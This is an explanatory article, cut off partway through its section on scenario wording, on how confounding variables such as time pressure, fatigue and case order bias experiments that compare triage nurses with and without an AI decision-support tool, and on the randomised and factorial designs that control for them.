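# Confounding variables in human-AI triage experiments and the designs that control for them

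## What a triage experiment compares and what confounding means

Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need attention. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse measures a new patient's vital signs, asks what is wrong and assigns an urgency level, which largely determines how long the patient waits. Some hospitals now give their triage nurses an AI tool that suggests a level. A human-AI triage experiment compares how well people sort cases with and without such a tool. A confounding variable is, roughly, anything else that differs between those two conditions and affects how well people sort. Time limits, tiredness, the wording of the cases and earlier experience with the tool can all be confounding variables, and researchers can mistake their effects for an effect of the AI.

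### Urgency levels and the two kinds of error

More than 70% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that runs from level I for the most critically ill patients to level V for those who need the least care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than the reference answer, which delays care for people who may be in danger. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent, which can use beds and tests that other patients need.

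Both errors are common, though how common depends a good deal on the scoring method. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) reviewed the electronic records of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. They judged each triage level by how many kinds of tests and treatments the visit went on to use and whether staff had to make a critical intervention. By that standard, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. The standard is demanding because it assumes that a nurse could have known when the patient arrived what the patient would turn out to need. Under-triage was more common than over-triage in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, in which 69 triage nurses from four Swiss hospitals each rated 30 written cases.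 They rated 59.6% correctly, under-triaged 26.8% and over-triaged 13.6%.

We can't conclude much about Californian and Swiss nurses from this, because the cases, setting and scoring all differed. An accuracy figure for nurses with an AI tool is just as hard to interpret by itself. It has to be compared with a second figure from similar people, on similar cases, scored against the same reference answers.

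### Person alone, person with AI, AI alone

A typical tool takes data that the nurse already collects (age, vital signs, main complaint), estimates the patient's risks and converts them into a suggested triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments adopted. It predicts the chance of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission, and within seconds displays a level from 1 to 5 with reasons. The nurse can overrule it.

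A triage experiment can then compare three performances: the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone. Developers usually know how the AI performs alone from testing it on stored data, but this gives little information about the other two, because nurses can ignore a very accurate tool and get no benefit, or benefit from a mediocre one if they know when to follow its advice.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest demonstration. It analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% of cases after seeing it. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but it did not significantly improve them. The algorithm by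 itself tended to do worse than the judge with or without it, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. That last comparison did not need a separate AI-alone arm (an arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares), because the algorithm produces a recommendation for every case whether or not anyone sees it. However, when the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on the algorithm's performance by itself. Written triage cases with a fixed reference answer avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic.

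In an invented example, an evaluator recruits 40 triage nurses, gives each 60 written cases, and has an AI tool that suggests an urgency level for each case. Each case has a reference answer, so each of the 2,400 decisions can be scored as correct, too low or too high. The evaluator can get the AI-alone score in an afternoon by running the tool on the cases by itself, but it is harder to measure how much the tool changes the nurses' decisions.

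### One decision, two potential outcomes

For a single nurse and a single case, Y(1) is 1 if she would give the reference level with the suggestion on her screen, and 0 if she would not. Y(0) is defined the same way without the suggestion. These are the decision's two potential outcomes, and the effect of assistance is Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is 1 if she would give the reference level only with the suggestion, −1 if she would give it only without the suggestion, and 0 if the suggestion makes no difference.

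We can observe only one of the two. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, call estimating the missing one the central challenge of causal inference. The nurse can't supply it by rating the same case again with the tool switched on, because she has already seen the case, which makes the second rating a different decision.

Averages are easier to measure. Suppose that out of every 100 decisions, 66 would be right either way, 21 wrong either way, 9 right only with the AI and 4 right only without it. Unaided accuracy is then 70%, aided accuracy is 75%, and the average effect is 5 percentage points. A well-run experiment can estimate these three figures, but not the 9 and the 4, because that would require seeing both outcomes of the same decision. The averages would be the same if the AI corrected 30 decisions and spoiled 25, so they don't support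 the claim that it "helped in 5% of cases".

The average that an experiment is meant to estimate is its estimand. The evaluator has to specify beforehand which nurses, cases and version of the tool it covers, what time limit applies, and how decisions are scored. Overall accuracy may well be the wrong measure, because a tool that pushes borderline ratings up one level could reduce under-triage and increase over-triage while leaving accuracy unchanged, and that difference matters to a hospital. In the notation of *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026), the assistance affects the patient only through the decision that the person makes. An experiment can therefore produce a null result even when the tool's advice is sound, if that advice is poorly delivered.

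Now suppose that the evaluator simply compares some aided decisions with some unaided ones. Writing E for an average, the observed gap splits into two parts:

E(Y | aided) − E(Y | unaided) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | aided) + { E(Y(0) | aided) − E(Y(0) | unaided) }

The part before the braces is the effect of the AI on the decisions that had it. The part inside the braces is confounding, the difference that would have existed with no AI in either group because the aided decisions involved better nurses, easier cases, or quieter hours. Under random assignment, such as a coin toss for each decision, getting the AI has no connection with the nurse's skill or the difficulty of the case, so the term in braces averages zero over repeated tosses. The evaluator does not need to measure skill or difficulty, or even to have thought of them.

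### Time pressure as confounder, modifier, mediator and noise

Although confounding has an agreed formal definition, *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) found no consensus on what the word "confounder" means and compared several candidate definitions. Textbooks usually define a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, which Bashir and colleagues adopt while admitting that it simplifies. This definition fits experiments poorly, since only random assignment causes the exposure in a randomised trial. People who evaluate AI systems tend to use the word more broadly, for anything other than the AI that differs between the arms and affects the result, and that is the useful sense here.

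Whether a variable is a confounder depends on how it relates to the experiment. Time pressure, for example, can relate to the same experiment in four ways.

If the unaided nurses have 30 seconds per case and the aided nurses have as long as they like, time pressure is a confounder, because the aided nurses would do better even without the tool.

If every nurse gets 30 seconds per case, time pressure no longer biases the comparison, but it may still be an effect modifier, a condition that changes the size of the AI's effect. For example, nurses with two minutes per case might go from 74% to 77% with the tool, while nurses with 30 seconds go from 60% to 70%. Both comparisons are fair, and the effect is 3 points in the first setting and 10 in the second. An evaluator who tested only at 30 seconds would have a correct estimate for hurried nurses but no estimate for nurses with more time. Time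 pressure that is equal in both arms therefore limits where a result applies but doesn't make it wrong. Reviewers often confuse this limit with confounding ("the study is confounded, the nurses were rushed"), but the two problems need different remedies.

Time can also be a mediator, something that the AI changes and through which it affects the result. Reading the suggestion might take ten of the thirty seconds, or the suggestion might settle the easy cases at a glance and leave more time for the hard ones. Either change is part of the effect of assistance, so an analyst who "controls for" decision time removes part of the effect under study. Worse, the adjustment can create a bias that randomisation had removed. Suppose the AI speeds nurses up. Hard cases take longer, so an aided decision that took 90 seconds probably involved a very hard case, while an unaided one that took 90 seconds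 may have involved an ordinary case. Matching on time would then compare harder aided cases with easier unaided ones. Decision time is then a collider, the term that Bashir and colleagues explain for a variable with two or more causes. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between causes that were unrelated.

Effort can count as either a confounder or a mediator, depending on the estimand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials that measure how AI access affects human performance, warns that access may raise motivation and so confound estimates of productivity. It advises researchers to log effort and report results with and without controls for time. But if the tool itself makes nurses try harder, the extra effort is part of the effect for a hospital that wants to know what will happen when it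 installs the tool, and a nuisance for a developer who wants to know whether the suggestions carry useful information. Researchers who report a time-adjusted estimate should warn that it answers a narrower question under stronger assumptions.

Lastly, time pressure can be noise, as when phone calls and interruptions from colleagues affect both arms equally and at random times. This makes scores vary more and the estimate less precise. A larger experiment corrects the loss of precision, but it would not remove confounding.

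### A before-and-after study of the 40 nurses

The simplest way to test the tool is without random assignment. In the morning, the 40 nurses rate 30 of their cases unaided and get 70% right. In the afternoon, they rate the other 30 with the AI and get 78% right. The 8-point difference may not be due to the AI, because the time of day and the cases also changed.

By the afternoon, however, the nurses have also had a morning's practice with the format, and they are tired. Perhaps the AI added 5 points, practice added 6 and fatigue took away 3. Perhaps not:

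| AI | Practice | Fatigue | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +6 | −3 | +8 |
| +8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| 0 | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| −1 | +9 | 0 | +8 |

The study produces one number, 8, but explaining it involves three unknowns, or four if the afternoon's cases happened to be easier. Every row fits the data perfectly, including the one in which the tool does harm. Recruiting 4,000 nurses would make the estimate of 8 very precise, but every row would still fit.

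A control group makes it possible to choose between the rows. Suppose we randomly assign 20 of the nurses to keep working unaided in the afternoon. If the top row is correct, practice adds 6 points to their score and fatigue takes away 3, so they score 70 + 6 − 3 = 73%. The aided nurses score 78%, and the 5-point gap is the AI's effect. This calculation doesn't require measuring practice or fatigue, but it does assume that each has the same effect in both groups. If the tool makes the afternoon less tiring, the gap will also include the benefit of reduced fatigue, which is a mediated effect of the AI.

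Besides practice and fatigue, regression to the mean can distort a before-and-after comparison. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a care service for older people whose clients used hospitals less after they joined. Some may have joined just after a health crisis, in which case their hospital use would have fallen anyway. The same effect would make the AI look more effective than it is if a hospital gave it first to the nurses with the worst scores last quarter. *How to study improvement interventions* adds trends already under way, and notes that a non-random comparison group helps with these but that a suitable one is often hard to find.

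Real evaluations of AI triage also take this form. Levin and colleagues, whose lead author works for Danaher Diagnostics, based their financial analysis on the 180 days before and after each of the three departments switched the tool on. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for confounders they attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Adjustment can only account for recorded variables, and they concede that any unmeasured confounding left in the estimate would carry over into their financial figures. The rollout began in May 2021, so the earliest "before" period would have run through the pandemic winter, which was not a normal baseline for an emergency department. The 15.6-minute estimate may be about right, but the design offers no way to check it.

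### How confounding survives random assignment

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists internal validity as one of five principles and describes it as whether researchers can credibly attribute the observed difference between the arms to access to a specific AI system rather than to confounders. A trial that meets this principle supports the fairly narrow claim that the AI as defined caused the difference for these participants over this period. It does not support claims about other hospitals or later versions of the model, or about the mechanism unless the trial tested that too.

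Randomisation ensures this, but it makes the arms alike only at the moment of assignment. According to *Exchangeability of Measures of Association Before and After Exposure Status Is Flipped*, we need not expect confounding in a sufficiently large randomised trial if no participants are lost and everyone is analysed in the arm they were assigned to, but we should almost always expect some in more realistic settings. Three routes to confounding matter most in triage experiments.

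Aided nurses may get more than the AI, such as a cleaner screen or a twenty-minute training session that also refreshes their knowledge of the urgency scale. The trial then measures the combined effect. The guidelines recommend giving the unaided arm a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features disabled, and giving everyone the same training. It is harder to hide from nurses whether they have the AI. Those without it may get discouraged and make less effort, which inflates the AI's apparent effect, or work harder to prove themselves, which shrinks it.

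Decisions may also affect each other. A nurse who has seen the tool's suggestions on twenty cases may rate the twenty-first differently even when the tool suggests nothing, so that her "unaided" decision is no longer the one she would have made without ever seeing the tool. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

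And people or data may go missing unevenly. If the unaided nurses who struggle most give up halfway, those who remain are a stronger group than chance put there, and the AI looks less useful than it is. (The guidelines use this very example and get the direction wrong: they have it inflating the AI's effect.)

### Chance imbalance with few nurses

Random assignment can produce unequal groups even when it is done perfectly. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* (Saint-Mont, 2015) takes an extreme example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a fair coin toss decides which of two patients gets the treatment. Whichever patient gets it, the effect of the treatment can't be separated from the differences between the two people.

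Saint-Mont then calculates how quickly the problem shrinks as groups grow. In this calculation, half of all people have a given trait, and two groups are comparable if the numbers of people with the trait differ by no more than a fifth of the group size. Random assignment produces comparable groups 66% of the time with 5 people per group, 74% with 10, 88% with 25 and 96% with 50. For several independent traits these probabilities multiply, so with 25 people per group the chance that five traits are all balanced drops to 53%. With 20 nurses in each arm, the same formula gives 85% for one trait and about 43% for five.

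Suppose that half of all triage nurses are experienced, that experienced nurses score 10 points higher than novices, and that one arm ends up with four more experienced nurses than the other. The arms still count as comparable under Saint-Mont's definition, but the imbalance shifts the gap between their scores by 2 points, against a true effect of 5. Giving each nurse more cases, even 600, would not reduce this shift, because each arm would still have the same 20 nurses.

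Saint-Mont concludes from this that randomisation is overrated, and calls the imbalance confounding. Most statisticians would resist that word. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* reports Greenland's own view that randomisation makes the estimate right on average over many hypothetical repetitions, and that larger groups can make severe confounding as improbable as one likes. A correctly calculated confidence interval also allows for chance imbalances between randomised groups, but not for the hidden differences in a before-and-after study. This seems sound as a defence of the procedure, but an evaluator with 40 nurses runs it only once, and a correct interval is little help if it stretches from −3 to 13. With so few people, it makes sense to measure the obvious traits, especially experience, before assigning anyone, and to design the assignment so that the groups are balanced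 on them.

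## Setting time pressure and managing fatigue

The evaluator with 40 nurses also has to decide how long they get for each case and how many cases they rate in one sitting. Nurses on duty rarely work against a clock. For *Assessments Under Pressure*, Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025) interviewed 11 British triage nurses, who blamed the pressure they worked under on patient numbers, lack of space and short staffing. One described having to spot the sickest patients in a corridor full of people who all needed observations. Experiments usually create time pressure with a countdown instead. A countdown is easier to standardise, but a nurse who overruns it only loses one answer and doesn't keep other patients waiting, as she would in an emergency department.

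### What a time limit does to decisions

People start from the first answer they have and adjust it as they check further. With less time, they check less and stop adjusting sooner. The effect of time pressure on their use of AI advice depends on when the advice arrives. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments with lay people. In one, the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered before seeing the advice, and those with more time were more willing to accept it. Time pressure seems to have kept people close to whichever answer came first, the AI's in one experiment and their own in the other.

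Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested several kinds of assistance by asking lay people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking them to medicines, so it required logic but no medical knowledge. The best medicine scored 1, one that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each and were randomly assigned both the help they got and whether they saw timers. The timers showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could exceed it.

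| Assistance | Score without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers | Poor advice followed without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI advice shown with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| AI advice shown after a first answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mixture of the above | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

The timers made everyone faster. They also made people who saw the advice along with the puzzle more likely to follow advice that was wrong or second-best. Yet the advice helped more under time pressure, adding 23 points with timers and 11 without, because unaided people did so much worse when timed. The published standard errors give that 12-point difference a 95% range of roughly −2 to 26, which is wide mainly because each unaided group had only about 20 people. At the timed pace of 44 seconds per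 puzzle, an unaided person completes about 27 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 14 at the untimed pace of 86 seconds, and so solves more in total but gets a smaller share right. A hospital with a full waiting room might accept that trade, so it makes sense to report pace alongside accuracy.

Time pressure can also affect how people work after it is removed. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work four blocks of five minutes, with timers in every other block. After one timed block, people kept working fast even without timers. Averaged over the blocks, unaided people scored 58% without timers and 59% with them, so the timers seemed to do no harm. In the second experiment, however, scores were 15 points lower with timers. Chance may explain part of this difference, but a nurse who has just rated 30 cases against a countdown will probably still rush when it is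 removed, so it is safer to give each nurse one time setting throughout.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid 302 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people working alone get about 55% right. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer (wrong for half of the reviews) and could then change their own. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes, in random order: a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, the same bonus with an 80-cent deduction for a wrong one, and the bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds. The deduction made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but barely changed their accuracy. The deadline lowered accuracy slightly. People averaged about 30 seconds per review without a deadline but only about 20 with the 30-second limit, so a limit set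 at people's usual pace can still hurry them.

Haduong and Smith conclude that the deadline made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted to simply accepting its decision in the timed cases. Their measures don't quite fit this conclusion. Among people who saw an explanation with the verdict, those under the deadline abandoned a right answer for wrong advice more often, but abandoned a wrong answer for right advice less often. Greater reliance should have increased both. Perhaps hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. This is tentative, because in the regressions the pressure condition predicted accuracy but neither measure of reliance.

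### Pathologists against a countdown

Professionals provide a more relevant test. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants worked first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

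Without AI, the average estimate missed the reference value by 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and by 15.3 with one. With AI, it missed by 11.7 and 12.2. The error was thus lower in the AI round by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 with it. The gain was larger under the countdown, as in the alien puzzles, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, the analysis appears to have treated each person's four averages as if they came from four different people, which would have made a real difference harder to detect.

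Average reliance on the AI rose significantly under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). However, people were no more likely to give up a correct judgement for a wrong one that matched the AI's error, which they did in 19 of 280 decisions both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors were larger under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with only 19 in each group and a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance.

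The AI round always came second, which weakens any claim about the AI's effect because part of the gain may come from practice or memory of the images. Some of those 38 reversals would probably have happened without AI, since people who estimate the same image twice don't always land on the same side of a threshold. A group that repeated the task without AI would have settled both points. Comparisons between countdown and no countdown are sounder, because Rosbach and colleagues randomised which came first. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier short paper, covers the same 28 people, so it shouldn't count as a second study.

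### How far results from lay people carry over to triage

The direction of these effects probably carries over to triage better than their size. The alien puzzles require people to work through rules one at a time, so having less time directly worsens their answers. Experienced triage nurses can recognise a sick patient quickly, and Gorick and colleagues report that nurses move from structured to more intuitive assessment as they gain experience. This might protect experienced nurses' unaided accuracy from a time limit. The pathologists lost only 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when they worked unaided against the countdown, and those with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

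Clinicians may also use advice differently from crowdworkers judging hotel reviews, who do little better than chance and so have less reason to trust their first answer. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 recorded cases of injured children and asked, among other things, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In about half of the decisions, the clinician chose a first answer before hearing the physical exam findings. A correct recommendation made the clinician switch from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of the 203 decisions where they were still working on the case when it appeared.

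Evaluators can use the lay experiments as a warning that habits persist and as a list of things to measure, but it would be unwise to use their effect sizes to calculate how many nurses to recruit. A pilot with a handful of nurses gives a better estimate, though still a rough one.

### Fixing, varying or recording the time available

The simplest choice is to give every nurse the same time limit in both arms. All the decisions then contribute to a single comparison, which suits a small experiment. Mastrianni and colleagues did this, allowing the length of the recording plus 30 seconds in every arm, a margin they chose after a pilot. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations from a simulated AI as with no AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7), but this estimate applies only to that time limit.

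Even when both arms have the same time limit, clinicians may answer before the advice appears. In the trauma experiment, recommendations appeared only when the recording ended, and clinicians had already answered and moved on in 134 of the 408 decisions that should have included one. The result therefore reflects the effect of offering advice, which clinicians did not see in about a third of those decisions. In both arms, the clock should start when the case appears and keep running while the nurse reads any suggestion, because reading also takes time on duty.

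A strict time limit also leaves some cases unanswered. This happened in only 8 of the 816 trauma decisions, but a tighter limit could make it common, and the AI's measured effect would then depend on how unanswered cases are scored. Suppose that unaided nurses answer 37 of 60 cases correctly and run out of time on 6. They are right in 62% of all cases, but 69% of those they answered. If aided nurses answer every case and get 76% right, the AI's effect is 14 points when unanswered cases count as failures and 7 when they are excluded. Counting them as failures is usually more sensible for triage, because a patient without an urgency level still has to wait for one.

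Varying the limit at random takes more nurses, but it measures whether the AI's effect depends on time. This is a factorial design, one that combines the levels of two or more factors, here AI assistance and the time limit. Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns ten of the 40 nurses to each combination and gets these invented accuracies:

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
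| No time limit | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| Time limit | 62% | 76% | 14 points |

The AI helps in both rows, but by 8 points more under the limit. This difference between the two effects is the interaction:

(76 − 62) − (80 − 74) = 14 − 6 = 8

The AI lowers errors per 100 cases from 26 to 20 (23%) without the time limit and from 38 to 24 (37%) with it. Hurried nurses make more errors that the AI could correct, but that explains only part of the larger drop, because the percentage reduction is also larger.

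Now suppose that another evaluator tests the tool during busy shifts and takes the unaided figure from an earlier, untimed exercise. The evaluator then has only two of the four cells, 76% for aided nurses under the time limit and 74% for unaided nurses without it, and calculates an effect of 2 points. This is the AI's 14-point benefit under the limit minus the 12 points that unaided nurses lose under it, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect under either condition. The opposite mistake, comparing unhurried aided nurses with hurried unaided ones, gives an effect of 18 points.

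The two effects average 10 points, which is the right forecast only for a department that is rushed for half of its cases. A department that is rushed for 80% of its cases should expect 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 12.4 points, provided that the countdown realistically imitates its rushed hours.

The drawback is that the interaction is estimated less precisely than the average effect. If each of the four accuracies has a standard error of 3 points, the average effect does too, and its 95% range is about 4 to 16 points. The interaction has a standard error of 6 points and a range of about −4 to 20, because it combines the uncertainty in all four accuracies without averaging it. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many nurses. With 40 nurses, an evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the tool helps should probably fix the time limit at a realistic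 level, and vary it only if the tool's value under pressure is the main question.

Sometimes the evaluator can only record time pressure, because nobody should impose an artificial countdown on nurses assessing real patients. Recording also keeps the working conditions real. The time spent on each case can be a mediator, since the AI may change how long a decision takes. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses faster once they had AI support, and those working under higher stakes took longer. The number of patients waiting when the nurse opens the case is a better measure because it is set before that decision, though a tool that speeds up a whole department will eventually shorten the queue too. If the AI seems to help more when the queue is long, the reason may still be either the pressure or the kind of patient who arrives at busy hours.

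### Why error rates by shift cannot isolate fatigue

In an experiment, fatigue means a decline in performance with time on task. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, when radar operators began missing aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. They call this decline a vigilance decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as falling sensitivity or rising specificity, which means a tired observer may miss more real targets or may raise fewer alarms, including false ones.

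As in the before-and-after study, practice can mask fatigue, so performance may stay flat over a session even when both are present. The time of day also changes, and some nurses arrive fresh while others have already worked eight hours.

Hospital records don't separate the effect of fatigue from the effects of patients, staffing and crowding, which also differ between shifts. In *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors Affecting the Accuracy*, Mostafa and El-Atawi (2025) examined 800 triage decisions in hospitals in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Nurses got 45.9% wrong on the day shift, 52.3% in the evening and 36.8% at night. If tiredness at night were the main cause of errors, the night shift should not have the lowest error rate. Mostafa and El-Atawi attribute the evening peak to the greater density of cases, but it could also come from different patients or different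 nurses, and the night figure rests on only 68 decisions. The study has other weaknesses, such as listing triage durations of about two seconds, but even flawless records would not separate these causes.

Comparing the beginning and end of the same shift removes some of these differences. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading of an image and the final reading rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies late in shifts and when workloads were heavier. This is reasonable evidence that readings become less reliable late in a long shift, but the late images may have been harder or more urgent.

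Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, compared nurses on overlapping shifts at a Swedish telephone service, where they rate callers' urgency on a five-level scale. When the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, a nurse near the end of her shift and one who has just started take calls at the same hour, and which of them gets a given call is essentially random. Their callers should therefore be alike, while the nurses differ in how long they have worked. The researchers avoided comparing times of day because an exploratory look at 203,100 earlier decisions suggested that the mix of patients changes over the day.

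They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their most common rating and choose higher urgency levels. The study found strong evidence against both changes. In every main test, including comparisons before and after breaks, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. These tests don't show whether accuracy held up, because they compared the nurses' choices with one another and not with a reference answer.

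### Mammograms in forward and reverse order

Researchers can also study fatigue by varying case order. Two experts independently read every screening mammogram in England, usually in the same order, so if both tire, they are least alert for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned batches of mammograms to be read by the two experts in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1.19 million women and 360 readers. If fatigue caused readers to miss cancers, they should have caught more of them with opposite orders. The detection rates were 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points.

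In an exploratory analysis of single readers, detection stayed level over a batch of 40 women, while the share of women readers wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed the same readers over longer sessions and counted cancers found within three years of screening. As readers assessed 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers they caught didn't change noticeably.

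This later analysis was observational, since nobody assigned readers to long or short sessions. However, recall fell whether readers worked through a batch forwards or backwards, so the decline was not due to harder cases clustering at one end of the batch. The pattern also held among sessions of similar length, so it did not arise merely because quick, confident readers work longer.

The researchers suggest that readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, not better at seeing cancer. The recall rate rose partway back after a break. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), a smaller study at one English centre, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break. A shift towards fewer recalls can be harmful. In a Norwegian study that the 2024 paper discusses, false alarms fell over the first 100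 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell slightly.

A triage nurse who became more reluctant to assign high urgency levels would over-triage less and perhaps under-triage more, so the evaluator should plot both kinds of error against case position. The mammogram results don't justify very long sessions for nurses, because the mammogram readers chose their own pace and could take a break when tired, while a nurse with 60 cases to finish before going home can't.

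### Controlling for fatigue

The first control is a cap on session length. CLAHRC WM, a health research partnership in the English West Midlands, reports that the trial team suggested batches of up to 60 mammograms. But 40 mammograms take 20 to 30 minutes, while 60 written triage cases at 90 seconds each take an hour and a half. Two or three sessions of 20 to 30 cases seem more reasonable, with the same cap in both arms.

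Scheduled breaks limit fatigue and can help to measure it. Rest should relieve fatigue but leave most of what a nurse has learnt from practice, so an improvement straight after a break suggests that the nurse was tired before it. This evidence is stronger if the breaks come at random points, and the evaluator should check both kinds of error in case the nurse has only become more cautious. A few unscored cases at the start let the fastest learning happen before scoring begins. The experiments described above used one to three, which may be too few for an unfamiliar urgency scale.

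Each nurse should see the cases in her own random order. If everyone rated case 50 near the end, the evaluator could not separate the case's difficulty from the nurses' fatigue. Rosbach and colleagues used a Latin square, a set of orders in which every image appears equally often in each position. To control for time of day and earlier work, the evaluator can randomly assign nurses to arms within each starting time, separately for those who come before and after a shift. If each nurse works in both arms, counterbalanced sessions serve a similar purpose.

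These controls work only if the software records the position of every case, the time at which the nurse opened and answered it, the time at which the advice appeared, and when she last took a break. Most failures then leave a recognisable trace:

| Pattern in the data | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Nurses take as long with the limit as without it, and nobody runs out of time | The limit is too loose to create pressure |
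| Answers bunch in the last few seconds, with many blanks or middle ratings | The limit is too tight |
| Unlimited decisions are faster after a limited session than before one | Hurried habits have carried over |
| Some answers have earlier timestamps than the advice | Nurses never saw the advice |
| Both arms get worse with position and recover after a break | Fatigue |
| Both arms improve over the first ten cases | Too few practice cases |
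| Over-triage falls and under-triage rises with position | A change in caution, which overall accuracy may hide |
| One arm has more sessions late in the day or after a shift | Confounding by time of day or workload |

Fatigue that is equal in both arms may still be an effect modifier. The mammogram readers worked without AI, so their results can't settle this. Tired nurses might lean on the tool as hurried ones do, or the tool might save enough effort to delay fatigue. To find out, the evaluator can fit a line for each arm:

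accuracy = a + b × AI + c × position + d × AI × position

AI is 1 in the aided arm and 0 in the unaided arm, and position is the number of cases the nurse has already rated. The AI's effect is b on the first case and changes by d with each further case. If b is 4 points and d is 0.1, the effect grows to 9 points after 50 cases. It averages about 7 points over a 60-case session and about 5.5 over a 30-case session. Two teams could therefore test the same tool on similar nurses and report different average effects because one ran longer sessions.

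A positive d can mean that fatigue made the AI more useful or that the nurses learnt how to use it. Suppose the effect grows from 4 points in the first 20 cases to 10 in the last 20. If unaided accuracy fell from 74% to 66% while aided accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, the tool probably protected the nurses from fatigue. If unaided accuracy stayed at 70% while aided accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, they more likely learnt how to use the tool. The effect can also shrink because exposure to the tool, rather than tiredness, leads nurses to disregard its alerts. Evaluators can't distinguish these explanations from the gap between the arms alone, so they should report accuracy by case position for each arm separately.

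## Wording the scenarios, instructions and answers

After setting the time limit and session length, the evaluator writes the text the nurses will read. Researchers use "framing" for several different choices in that text. The evaluator can present a patient through a nurse's note or in the patient's own words. The evaluator can tell nurses that the tool is right 80% of the time, tell them that it is wrong 20% of the time, or leave out its accuracy. (Hiding that the advice comes from an AI is also possible, but that choice belongs with ablation.) The instructions may also include how many emergencies to expect and how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm. The answer form can offer five urgency levels, a choice between urgent and not urgent, or a box for free text.

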